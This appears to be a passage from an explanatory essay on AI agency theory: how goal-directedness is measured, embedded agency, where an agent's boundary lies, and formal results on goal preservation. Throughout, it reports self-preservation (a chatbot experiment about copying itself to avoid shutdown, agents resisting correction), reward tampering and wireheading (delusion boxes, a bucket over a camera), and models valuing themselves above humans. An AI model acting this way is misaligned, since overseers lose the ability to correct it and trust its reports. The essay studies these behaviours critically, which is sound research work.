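By this definition, an existing thermostat isn't an agent. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools, the thermostat carries on as before and makes the room colder and colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Likewise, Kenton and colleagues count the process of training a system by reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because its rule no longer changes. AlphaGo's network, which Orseau and colleagues thought strongly invites the intentional stance, would therefore generally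 not count once training is over.

A frozen machine can still pass the test if its fixed rule takes information about the world as input. A greenhouse computer that reads "the heater now cools" and stops using the heater for heat has adapted without any change to its code. Many language models can adapt in the same way to instructions in their prompts. Knowing that such a model is frozen is therefore not enough to tell whether it is an agent. Someone has to change the effects of its actions, tell it about the change, and see whether its behavior adapts.

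The test also helps when a system seems to be grabbing resources. Suppose a chess program learns to explore so many moves at once that the computer runs out of memory. The operating system shuts down other programs to make room, and the chess program then has more memory and plays better. Training would reinforce this habit even if nothing in the chess program represented the other programs. If the operating system were changed to shut down the chess program instead, retraining would probably remove the habit, but without retraining the finished program would repeat it and crash. Only the training process adapts, so it would be a mistake to infer that the finished program plans to take over the machine.

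*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the same idea under the name "functional agency", which concerns what a system does, whether or not it has experiences. Rao, by contrast, demands an account of a machine's inner life before any talk of its intentions.

However, the test is easy to pass. A thermostat would pass if it tried both of its switches every morning and kept the one that warms the room. Kenton and colleagues contrast their definition with a much stronger one by Richard Ngo, which lists self-awareness, planning, choosing actions by their consequences, large-scale aims, coherence and flexibility. The arguments about machines that resist being switched off depend on several of these properties.

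### How goal-directed is it?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that this causal definition gives only a yes or no answer and requires a person to label the mechanisms by hand. Their alternative, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), measures how much better one can predict a system's behavior by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

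To make the comparison, one needs to know how a system with that utility function would behave. Assuming perfect behaviour would be too strict, because clumsy systems can have goals too. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that the system could reach. For each level, they take the most random policy that reaches it, so that they assume nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision in situation $s$ these policies have the form

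$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}},$$

where $\beta$ expresses competence. With $\beta = 0$ the policy is pure chance, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfection. MEG picks the value of $\beta$ that predicts the system best and subtracts the accuracy of a random guess:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right],$$

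where $n$ is the number of available actions. For several decisions one adds up the terms.

A mouse sees cheese on the left or right with equal probability and runs towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth $-1$. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 80%, which corresponds to $\beta = \log 2$. Its average log-probability is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$, compared with $\log \tfrac12 = -0.69$ for a coin toss. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese gets the maximum, 0.69, and a mouse that ignores it gets 0.

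The score is 0 for any utility function whose value the system can't affect. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, since half the value of $\beta$ gives the same prediction. A simpler method that fixes $\beta$ at 1 lacks this property. For the mouse that always gets the cheese, doubling the utilities would raise the average log-probability from $-0.13$ to $-0.018$, so the mouse would seem more goal-directed even though its behavior hadn't changed.

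A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the hypothesis that it minimises cheese predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions. Ten choices among four directions allow a score of up to $10 \log 4 \approx 13.9$, so a chess program could outscore the mouse just because it makes more decisions.

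That maximum can be converted into the odds for the trolley. A score of 13.9 corresponds to odds of $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, for an agent known to want the corner and make no mistakes. Allowing for mistakes multiplies the odds by $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, and not knowing which of 100 destinations the agent wants divides them by 100. The result is 3,700 again. When the goal is unknown, MEG takes the best fit from a whole class of utility functions. It doesn't penalize the size of the class, so admitting more functions can never lower the score.

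The twitching motor can therefore count as goal-directed again, because it receives the maximum score if the class includes the function that rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues let the investigator choose which variables the utility may depend on. If the utility depends only on ripe tomatoes, which the twitching doesn't affect, the motor scores 0, but if it can depend on the motor's own position, the motor may score very well. The mathematics determines how goal-directed a system is *with respect to* a class of goals, but someone still has to decide which goals are worth worrying about.

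Luck can also raise a system's MEG score when the situation is poorly chosen. If the cheese is always on the right, the clockwork mouse that can only run right scores 0.69. The score becomes informative when the situation varies enough for a fixed habit to fail, as it does in Kenton and colleagues' experiments.

### Asking language models

These distinctions can be tested in language models, because anyone can give a model a goal in a prompt and then change the circumstances. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures how fully models use their abilities toward a given goal. The tasks required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan, and smaller subtasks were used to estimate each model's abilities. Suppose random choices would produce 50 kilos of tomatoes, a model's subtask results suggest it could produce 90, and it actually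 produces 70. It has used half of its ability, because it gained 20 of the 40 kilos it could have added to the random result. A weaker model might use a larger share of its ability and still produce only 65.

In tests of models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, most were not fully goal-directed. Goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, differed from task performance, and changed only moderately in response to motivational prompts.

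Separating effort from ability is useful but hard to do cleanly. A model might manage each subtask but be unable to combine them, and that missing skill would look like a lack of effort. The experimenters also supplied the goal, so a high score doesn't show that a model would pursue it without the prompt. A model with a different, hidden goal might neglect the assigned task, so a low score doesn't show that a model has no goals.

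Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that nobody had put in the prompt. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, and checked whether a single utility function could account for the answers. The fit was better for larger, more capable models. They concluded that value systems emerge in models as they grow. Some of the values they reported were disturbing, such as a model valuing itself above some humans.

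Their finding isn't trivial, unlike the twitching motor's utility function. One number per outcome can't fit arbitrary answers to all 4,950 pairs of 100 outcomes, so a model that answered at random would fail. But a good fit has several possible explanations. A forced choice between two outcomes can turn indifference into an apparent preference if the wording consistently tips the answer. A model trained on human writing may also have learned which outcomes people describe as better, and report that ranking without acting on it. Kenton and colleagues' test suggests a way to check. A researcher could give the model tools that affect an outcome it ranks highly, then reverse what the tools do, tell the model, and see whether it changes its behaviour to bring that outcome about.

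Coherent answers are also weak evidence that a goal is stable. A model could rank outcomes consistently today, then rank them consistently in a different order after its next round of training or in a long conversation that pushes it into another role. To test whether a goal lasts, researchers would have to repeat the questions across such changes and describe the same outcomes in different words. To test whether the model *protects* the goal, they would also need a situation where it can influence its own retraining, but where leaving the training alone would be the easier way to do its task.

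## Where does the agent end and its environment begin?

An experimenter testing whether a machine protects itself has to decide what counts as its survival. Suppose a grower copies the program that runs a greenhouse onto a new computer and scraps the old one. The system survives if "the system" means the exact code or any process that pursues the same goal, but not if it means the hardware.

| Event | The hardware | The exact code | A process with the tomato goal |
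|---|---|---|---|
| The grower moves the program to a new computer and scraps the old one | Ends | Survives | Survives |
| An update makes the program better at growing tomatoes | Survives | Ends | Survives |
| The grower rewrites the program to grow orchids | Survives | Ends | Ends |

"It will preserve itself" is at least three different predictions, depending on what "itself" refers to. A machine that wanted to preserve its hardware would resist the first event and accept the other two, while one that wanted to preserve its exact code would accept the first and resist the others.

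### Does the machine need a definition of "self"?

This problem came up in the 2012 thread under *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*. One participant argued that an agent with nearly any goal G has a reason to preserve itself. The software developer behind "Greenpeace by default" objected that saying "maximise paperclips" is easy, but formally defining a paperclip is very hard. He thought "self" was just as hard to define, at least if the definition had to let the machine improve itself without destroying itself.

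The other participant answered that nobody has to define either term. An agent that can reason about the world should be able to infer that G becomes much less likely if all copies of it are destroyed. Its idea of itself can also be informal, as long as it is good enough for the agent's purposes.

An agent can protect itself without knowing where it ends and its environment begins. A cat runs from a dog without a theory of personal identity. Similarly, a computer that runs a greenhouse doesn't need to identify which program it is. If it predicts a worse crop without the vent program, it has the same kind of reason to protect that program as to protect the pump.

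But this reasoning doesn't show that the computer will preserve *itself*. If a new controller with the same goal would grow more tomatoes, the computer should help the grower install it. The phrase "all copies of me" also assumes that copies count as the agent, so losing one of ten might not matter. The agent doesn't need a definition of itself, but anyone predicting its behaviour must specify what the agent believes G depends on.

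The developer also expected an AI to start out stupid, so it would have to care about itself before it had the foresight to work out why. This is a fair point about simple machines, which may have no representation of the computer running them. He also doubted that a program could examine itself and conclude "this agent works to maximise G" without an infinite regress. The regress would be a serious problem if the program had to simulate itself in full, but a rough summary such as "this program keeps the plants alive" is enough for the inference.

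### The player outside the game

The question doesn't arise in the standard formalism, which treats the agent and the environment as separate systems that exchange only actions, observations and rewards. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain, because nothing in the game can affect it.

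AIXI is an agent like Alexei. For a life of two steps, it chooses its first action by calculating

$$\max_{a_1}\sum_{e_1}\xi(e_1\mid a_1)\Big[r_1+\max_{a_2}\sum_{e_2}\xi(e_2\mid a_1e_1a_2)\,r_2\Big],$$

where $e_t$ is the observation and reward at step $t$, $r_t$ is the reward alone, and $\xi$ is AIXI's mixture of computable environments. The second "max" matters here. Whatever happens at step 1, the formula assumes that AIXI will still be there at step 2 and will choose the best action available.

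Suppose a red button pays 0.6 but also lets a vandal reprogram the agent, so that it pulls a useless lever at the second step. A green button pays 0.5 and leaves the program alone. At the second step a good lever pays 0.5 and the useless one pays nothing. If AIXI knows what the buttons and levers pay, it compares them like this:

| First action | AIXI's estimate | What it would really get |
|---|---|---|
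| Red button | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |
| Green button | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

AIXI presses the red button. It could avoid the mistake if it had evidence, perhaps from watching other machines, that rewards stop after a red button is pressed. But it would then believe that the good lever no longer gives rewards. The true explanation, that it will pull the wrong lever, isn't among its hypotheses. Likewise, AIXI can expect its rewards or observations to stop, but it can't connect this with the destruction of the computer that does its thinking.

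By construction, AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses can contain it or, as *From AGI to ASI* points out, another AIXI. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, call an agent in a separate box "immortal". They warn that an agent may tend towards very risky behaviour if it doesn't recognise that something outside could alter its memory or computer. So AIXI, the best-known formal model of a supremely intelligent agent, doesn't support the usual account of self-preservation. It would guard its hardware only if it had learned that damage to a certain box tends to precede low rewards.

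### The player inside the game

Demski and Garrabrant's second character, Emmy, lives inside the world she acts on. She is made of the same material as everything else, and because she is smaller than that world, she can't hold an exact model of it. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent *embedded* and group the difficulties it faces under four headings.

**Decision theory.** Emmy's choice is a fact about the world, so she may be able to deduce it if she knows herself well enough. Suppose she can take \$5 or \$10 and wants as much money as possible. If she is certain she will take the \$5, the probability of taking the \$10 is zero, and working out what she would get by taking the \$10 means dividing by zero.

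An agent that uses proofs to reason about its own actions can end up choosing the worse option. Suppose a program can take \$5 or \$10, and it takes the \$5 if it finds a proof of the statement "if I take the \$5, I get \$5, and if I take the \$10, I get nothing". Finding the proof would make the statement true, because the program would then take the \$5, and in logic an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. The program can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "a proof of P would make P true" can also prove P. Given enough time, the program therefore finds its proof and takes the \$5.

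**Embedded world-models.** An agent that has to fit inside its world can't model every detail of it, and a complete model of itself would be as big as the agent. Its predictions can also change what they predict. For example, Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else.

**Robust delegation.** An agent that improves itself has to trust a successor that is more intelligent and may not use the same concepts.

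An agent may create parts with goals of their own, which raises the problem of subsystem alignment. For example, if an agent wants to save the world and creates a part that only tries to make money, that part may propose plans that make money but wreck the world.

The last two problems directly concern what counts as the "self" in self-preservation. Emmy has to decide whether an improved successor is still her and whether a part that works against her goal belongs to her.

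### Letting the world run the agent

Orseau and Ring remove the boundary in two steps. First they let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code and memory, while a separate computer still does the agent's thinking. Then they take away the separate computer, so that the environment runs the agent too. If $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's memory at time $t$, the value of a history is

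$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\rho$ is a model of how the world develops, $u$ is a utility function and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to time $t$. The best agent is the starting program with the highest value among those up to some maximum length. This definition doesn't have AIXI's repeated "max", because someone chooses the program only once and the world then determines what happens to it. A program that pressed the red button would correctly get 0.6.

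Orseau and Ring's example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and a certain pattern inside the square is its "heart". The utility is 1 for every step in which the heart survives. Small patterns called gliders cross the grid and may destroy the heart, so a good starting program has to avoid them.

This exactly describes an agent that preserves itself, but the designers had to decide what it should preserve. They could instead have counted the live cells in the entire grid, and the best program might then sacrifice its original pattern. The program also needn't represent the utility function. The winning pattern might dodge gliders reliably without representing a heart.

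This realism almost removes the agent from the theory. Once the program starts to run, the boundary between agent and environment may blur or vanish, and $\pi_t$ just marks the part of the world that the utility function evaluates. Orseau and Ring list "Who is the agent?" among the questions their framework lets people discuss, but they don't answer it. They also admit that they know far too little about $\rho$, which represents our universe.

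Demski and Garrabrant object that the definition relies on a sort of superintelligent designer who surveys reality from outside and picks a program to put into it. Emmy can't step outside reality. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept that the framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Both objections are fair if the aim is to learn how an embedded agent should reason. The framework is better at stating what a designer would be trying to achieve.

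### Universal agents that predict themselves

A less drastic repair keeps actions and observations but makes the agent predict both. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct version, *joint AIXI*, which treats actions and observations as one sequence and looks for simple programs that would produce it. This can fail even in an easy case. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when the agent has set the switch to "on". For some uncomputable sequences of switch settings, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident about the lamp. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 solves the problem for every deterministic environment, but probably not for random ones. The failure also requires an adversary to choose the settings, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

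*Reflective AIXI*, which researchers at MIRI developed in 2015, adds an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and it answers at random where a definite answer would cause a paradox. With it, an AIXI-like agent can include itself and other agents like it in its set of hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Its serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how the theory would apply to a machine that improves itself.

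*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on reflective oracles. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent. What an agent learns about itself can therefore be evidence about the rest of the world, especially if the world contains similar agents. A preference for simple hypotheses naturally creates this connection, because a hypothesis is shorter when agents share a program. Describing two greenhouse computers takes about 2,000 bits if each has its own 1,000-bit program, but only slightly more than 1,000 if they share one.

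Where an agent draws its boundary can affect how it plays the prisoner's dilemma with a copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats its opponent's choice as fixed does better by defecting, whatever that choice is. But if the agent assigns probability $q$ to its opponent making the same choice it does, cooperating has an expected value of $3q$ and defecting has an expected value of $5(1-q)+q=5-4q$. Cooperating is better when $q$ is above $5/7$, or about 71%. Demski and Garrabrant note that such an agent might think it controls both copies' actions or only its own, depending on where it draws the boundary around "yourself".

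*From AGI to ASI* credits this work with addressing both AIXI's inability to consider itself part of the world and its inability to consider other agents like itself. The button example suggests that this depends on how the agent plans. A version that plans one step ahead and predicts its own later actions can foresee that it will pull the wrong lever, but a version that plans its entire future optimally still evaluates the red button as if it would choose the best lever afterwards.

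*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* acknowledges several limits. Its agents are uncomputable, and they can predict each other consistently only if they all use the same oracle. Dogmatic beliefs like those Leike and Hutter constructed can become harder to escape, because an embedded agent may take its own departure from routine as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. How such an agent could safely change its own goals or decision rule is still an open problem.

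### Is the boundary a choice of description?

All these theories start with somebody deciding what the agent is. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measurement of agency can avoid such decisions. Under the definition they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. Whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on a commitment by the observer, and they call the four commitments together a *reference frame*.

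Observers can draw the boundary between an agent and its environment in different places. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holding a stick may use it to feel the way, as part of the body, or may examine it as an object. Similarly, one observer of a learning program may count the random number generator and the entire neural network as the agent, while another counts only the last few layers. The best policy can differ between the two because the agent receives different inputs. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged this about their own test. Whether the system has a goal depends on the observer's rule for excluding trivial goals, such as one attributed to a twitching motor. A fixed policy counts as adaptive if any change in its output is enough, but not if the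 policy itself must change.

Abel and colleagues argue for this philosophically and don't offer a formal proof. They show convincingly that the observer has to choose, but they go too far in calling the choices "arbitrary". Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, yet a traffic court can easily settle on measuring speed relative to the road. Some boundaries usually suit the question being asked better than others. A grower who wants to know whether cutting the power will stop the vents needs to include the backup computer in the next building inside the boundary.

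*When is an action caused from within* (2019) suggests that a stricter definition might find the boundary in a system's causal structure, using mathematics from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, to determine which elements of a network make up the agent. In the paper's simulations, however, the researchers chose the agent's parts in advance. Even a successful method would start from a list of elements and their connections, which Abel and colleagues would count as part of the frame.

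An observer's choice of boundary doesn't determine what a machine will defend. If the greenhouse computer's calculations give weight to the backup, it will act to keep the backup running, whether or not the observer counts the backup as part of the computer. The choice of boundary affects only whether this behaviour looks like self-preservation or concern for another machine.

### One agent or many services?

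The largest version of this choice is whether general intelligence belongs to one agent. Nearly everyone in the earlier debate assumed that it did. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that this assumption comes from modelling advanced AI on an idealised human decision-maker. He proposed looking at how people develop AI systems and what the systems do. Developers build services that perform tasks, such as translation or design. Developing a new service is also a task, so AI can increasingly automate it. The result would be *comprehensive AI services*, a collection in which agents are one kind of product among many and which can supply a service for any task, including tasks nobody has thought of yet.

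In his talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) said, "Automated service development is general intelligence". On this view, a civilisation could have superhuman general intelligence before anyone built an AGI agent, and could use it to deal with such agents if they appeared.

Drexler also maintains that a system of services isn't equivalent to a single agent that maximises utility, even if each service is a rational agent. Voting provides a simple case. Suppose three services choose the greenhouse's crop by majority, and each has a consistent ranking:

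| Service | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | Tomatoes | Cucumbers | Peppers |
| Water | Cucumbers | Peppers | Tomatoes |
| Sales | Peppers | Tomatoes | Cucumbers |

In a group of three, two members prefer tomatoes to cucumbers, two prefer cucumbers to peppers, and two prefer peppers to tomatoes. The group's majority preferences are circular, so no utility function over crops can represent them. If an AGI were such a group, there would be no "AGI's utility function" for an argument to start from, even though each member has a utility function.

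However, a collection of services without a single utility function can still do harm. Drexler's report has a chapter on the "ample risks" of services, which could empower bad actors or help somebody build a dangerous agent. The report also calls for further study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging from the collection. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, calls the ideas important but expresses scepticism about many of his conclusions.

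An owner who wants money, and doesn't much care how the machine earns it, may prefer a single agent that needs no supervision to several services that someone has to combine. This is one reason to doubt Drexler's view that AGI agents offer no compelling value because services can do the same work.

Another reason is that combining services can create an agent at a higher level. In the 2012 thread, one participant proposed a safe AI that only makes predictions. Someone replied that the humans and the predictor together would form an optimisation process too powerful for the humans to steer. The humans would choose a future that looked good without understanding its details or how it would be reached. Another participant asked whether a person with Google is such a process. Adding a tool doesn't automatically take control away from a person, but a search engine leaves the planning to the user,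 and a powerful predictor might not.

### What "its goals" refers to in a present system

With today's language models, people use "the model" to mean at least four things. The *weights* are the numbers that training produced, stored in a file. An *instance* is one run of those weights on a particular conversation. A *model with tools* is a model plus software that lets it keep notes, run programs or send messages. A *group* is several instances that work together.

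*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) describes an agent's situation by its accessible history, its repertoire of possible actions and its external environment. These make a useful checklist for the four candidates. The weights alone have no repertoire, since a file does nothing until a computer runs it. An instance can produce text, and tools turn some of that text into actions. The other differences matter more for goals:

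| Candidate | History it can use | What ends it | What "its goals" would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Whatever training left in the numbers | Deleting every copy, or retraining | Tendencies that appear across many conversations |
| **Instance** | The weights and its own conversation | The end of the run | What it pursues in this conversation |
| **Model with tools** | Saved notes and files as well | Losing the notes or the software | A project that continues from one run to the next |
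| **Group** | Messages and shared files | Breaking up the arrangement | What the members together bring about |

Where we draw the agent's boundary changes what Bostrom's argument about goal protection predicts. Suppose an instance of a model is prompted to plan this week's watering. If that is its only goal, it has no reason to interfere with next month's retraining, which won't affect this week's plants. But if the model's weights make it tend to favour tomatoes in every conversation, an instance may have a reason to protect that tendency, because later instances will act on it, even though they will remember nothing of its conversation. An instance that writes notes for its successor just before its run ends is preserving the project while accepting its own end.

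An experimenter can find out where a goal resides by exchanging the parts. Suppose one model's notes describe a tomato project, another's describe an orchid project, and the experimenter tries all four combinations of weights and notes. The figures below, which are invented, give the share of runs that favour tomatoes:

| | Tomato notes | Orchid notes |
|---|---|---|
| **First model's weights** | 90% | 15% |
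| **Second model's weights** | 85% | 10% |

Changing the notes makes a difference of 75 percentage points, compared with 5 for changing the weights. In this case the goal belongs mainly to the notes, and retraining the model while keeping the notes would hardly change the goal. The software around a model can also change what the model can do, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed, so a result about the weights in one setup may not hold in another.

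It can be unclear how many agents a group contains. Suppose five instances check a plan, and each has a 1% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. All five would miss it once in ten billion cases if their errors were independent, but once in a hundred if they share weights and always make the same mistake. For catching flaws, then, five copies are closer to one checker than to five.

A group can also act as if it had a goal that none of its members has. For example, one instance might raise the price of tomatoes whenever a shop's stocks are low, while another holds back deliveries whenever prices are rising. Together they would create and sustain a shortage. An observer who watched only the group might conclude that it wanted scarcity, but someone who tested each instance alone would find only a pricing rule and a delivery rule.

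## What can be proved about goals once the assumptions are written down?

If somebody specifies what an agent is, what its goal is about and how it chooses its actions, a mathematician can derive some of its behaviour. Most proofs about AI goals are attempts to make one informal argument precise. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will try to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and keep their goals from changing. He called these tendencies drives and argued that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

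People still make the argument in this form. For Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), a reporter asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, whether the language model Claude has a survival instinct. He answered with a claim about any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals. The reporter also describes an experiment that led Hinton to remark that chatbots want to survive as people do. The experimenters told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, announced that the company was shutting it down, and explained how it might copy itself to another server. Because they supplied the goal and put it above everything else, the experiment is poor evidence about agents with other goals.

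### Will an agent keep its goal?

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument that an agent has reason to protect its goals into a theorem about an agent that can rewrite itself at any time. One part of each action affects the world, for instance by opening a vent, and the other selects the utility function the agent will use from the next step on. The agent adds up utility over all future steps, with each step counting $\gamma < 1$ times as much as the one before.

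Suppose the greenhouse computer can swap its tomato goal for a function that gives every season the top score of 1, whatever happens. Its crops currently score 0.7 a season under the tomato goal. After a swap it would neglect the plants, and later crops would score only 0.1 under that goal. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, keeping the goal is worth $0.7/(1-0.9) = 7$. The value of swapping depends on which utility function the computer applies to later seasons and on how it expects to behave in them.

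| Kind of agent | Judges later seasons by | Expects to follow later | Keeping the goal | Swapping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedonistic** | The function it will have then | Its present policy | 7 | 10 |
| **Ignorant** | Its present function | Its present policy | 7 | 7 |
| **Realistic** | Its present function | The policy it will have then | 7 | 1.6 |

The hedonistic computer values the swap at $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, the highest possible value, so the swap is always optimal for this kind of agent. The ignorant computer's forecast leaves out the effect of the swap on its own behaviour, much as AIXI overlooked what the red button would do to it. It is therefore indifferent to the swap and may damage itself by accident. The realistic computer expects the swap to bring one more good crop followed by poor ones, which is worth $0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.1/(1-0.9) = 1.6$, so it keeps its goal.

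The general proof for realistic agents is short. Suppose the agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, and at some step it picks a successor that would do worse by that function after some possible observation. Keeping the old policy would then have had a higher expected value, so picking the successor was not optimal, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning applies at every later step. Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly a tautology. An earlier proposition in Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily, and allows harmless changes, such as making the program faster.

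Whether an agent would keep its utility function depends on how it values the future, which intelligence alone doesn't determine. A more intelligent hedonistic agent would swap its utility function sooner. Omohundro himself discussed some exceptional systems that would want to modify their utility functions.

The theorem also relies on a less visible assumption, that the agent's modifications affect what it observes only through its later actions, so nobody else can reward or punish it for having a particular goal. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Häggström's paperclip machine, which a stronger machine rewards for adopting another goal, or Bostrom's agents that change their goals to win the trust of partners. It also doesn't cover Wang's NARS, because NARS doesn't choose its actions by maximising a fixed function.

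A realistic agent can still be unsafe. Everitt and colleagues expect it to resist designers who want to correct a badly specified utility function. They didn't prove this, because in their model only the agent can change the function. They also point out that exploration usually lowers expected utility, so the agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. That would undo the fix other researchers proposed for AIXI's dogmatic beliefs.

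### Can it cheat without changing its goal?

Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that could rewrite its utility function to give every position the maximum score. According to the theorem about realistic agents, the program won't do this if it is realistic, but it may still cheat in a simpler way, by tampering with the software that reports who won.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this possibility with an imaginary device called the *delusion box*. All of the agent's observations pass through the box, which the agent can program to alter them. A crude version has existed in practice. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions a program that was rewarded for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

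Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan the same way but have different goals. They called their results "statements" backed by "arguments" because not all of the results have rigorous proofs.

The *reinforcement-learning agent* maximises reward, which is part of what it observes. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the existence of a delusion box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using one. Programming the box to show a reward of 1 is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent gets full reward in every world without a box. It will therefore use the box at the latest when

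$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work brings 0.6 per step, the agent starts to cheat by the time it is 71% sure that the box exists.

The *goal-seeking agent* has the goal of receiving a particular sequence of observations, such as camera images of a full crate, and the value of success halves with every step it takes. If the box can display the images in three steps and the real crop takes ten, the agent will use the box once it assigns a probability above $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%, to the box working. The *prediction-seeking agent* has the goal of predicting its next observation correctly. It programs the box to show something perfectly predictable and stops receiving information from the world.

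Only Orseau's *knowledge-seeking agent* keeps looking, because images that it programmed itself can't tell it which greenhouse it is in.

This result depends on what the utility function is defined over, since the other three agents value only observations. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard recommends defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead. A computer that knows it has hung a poster in front of its camera doesn't infer that it has more tomatoes. This approach requires an accurate model, but Hibbard replies that agents with inaccurate models have simpler problems, like a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. He is right, but someone still has to identify which part of the model represents tomatoes, and Sotala's argument was mostly about how hard that is.

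Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In one case, the reinforcement-learning agent either keeps its program or becomes a "simpleton" that sets the box to zero reward for ever. The agent can give itself full reward while its program is intact, but it gets nothing once it becomes the simpleton. Maximising reward therefore requires exactly the same behaviour as preserving its code, so the agent acts as if survival were its only goal.

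This is one of the clearest derivations of self-preservation in the literature, but it depends on the simpleton, the program that would replace the agent. If that program also set the box to full reward, the agent would lose nothing by being replaced and would have no reason to protect its code.

### What if the reward is only a message?

Ring and Orseau's agent has the goal of getting reward. A designer might hope that a better agent would treat reward as information about what people want. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that this doesn't remove the problem, because such an agent can never tell the message from what it refers to. Their agent has a learned goal and plans in an unknown environment. Applied to the greenhouse, the argument goes roughly like this:

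1. The grower again rewards the computer by the scale under the picking crate, and the computer has to work out what earns reward.
2. It considers two hypotheses, that reward depends on tomatoes and that it depends on the reading. Both fit everything it has seen. This step assumes that the computer can think of both and has no strong built-in preference for the one the grower intended.
3. It puts a brick in the crate. The tomato hypothesis predicts no extra reward, but the extra reward arrives. This assumes that the test is cheap and that the computer sees the point of running it.
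4. The computer now expects the most reward from controlling the reading and keeping the grower away from the scale. It succeeds if some available action would achieve this and the grower can't stop it.

The second step largely determines how fast the computer's beliefs change. Suppose it starts 99% sure that tomatoes count, and on that hypothesis a brick has a 0.1% chance of bringing reward by accident. After one brick brings reward, the odds in favour of the scale reading are $0.01 \times 1$ to $0.99 \times 0.001$, or about ten to one. If the computer initially gives the scale reading only a one-in-a-million chance, the same result leaves it 99.9% sure of tomatoes, and a second independent test with that result brings it to about even odds. A built-in preference for the intended goal delays the problem, but it helps much more if it also leads the computer not to run the test.

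A third hypothesis also fits all the observations, which is that tomatoes are what matters and a brick just makes the scale give a false reading. The computer can accept this and still use bricks if it plans for the reward it will receive. To behave as the grower hopes, it has to aim for whatever the reward was evidence *for*. Such an agent could be designed using inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour. Cohen and colleagues discuss this approach and four others, including imitating people and planning only a short time ahead, and have concerns about all five.

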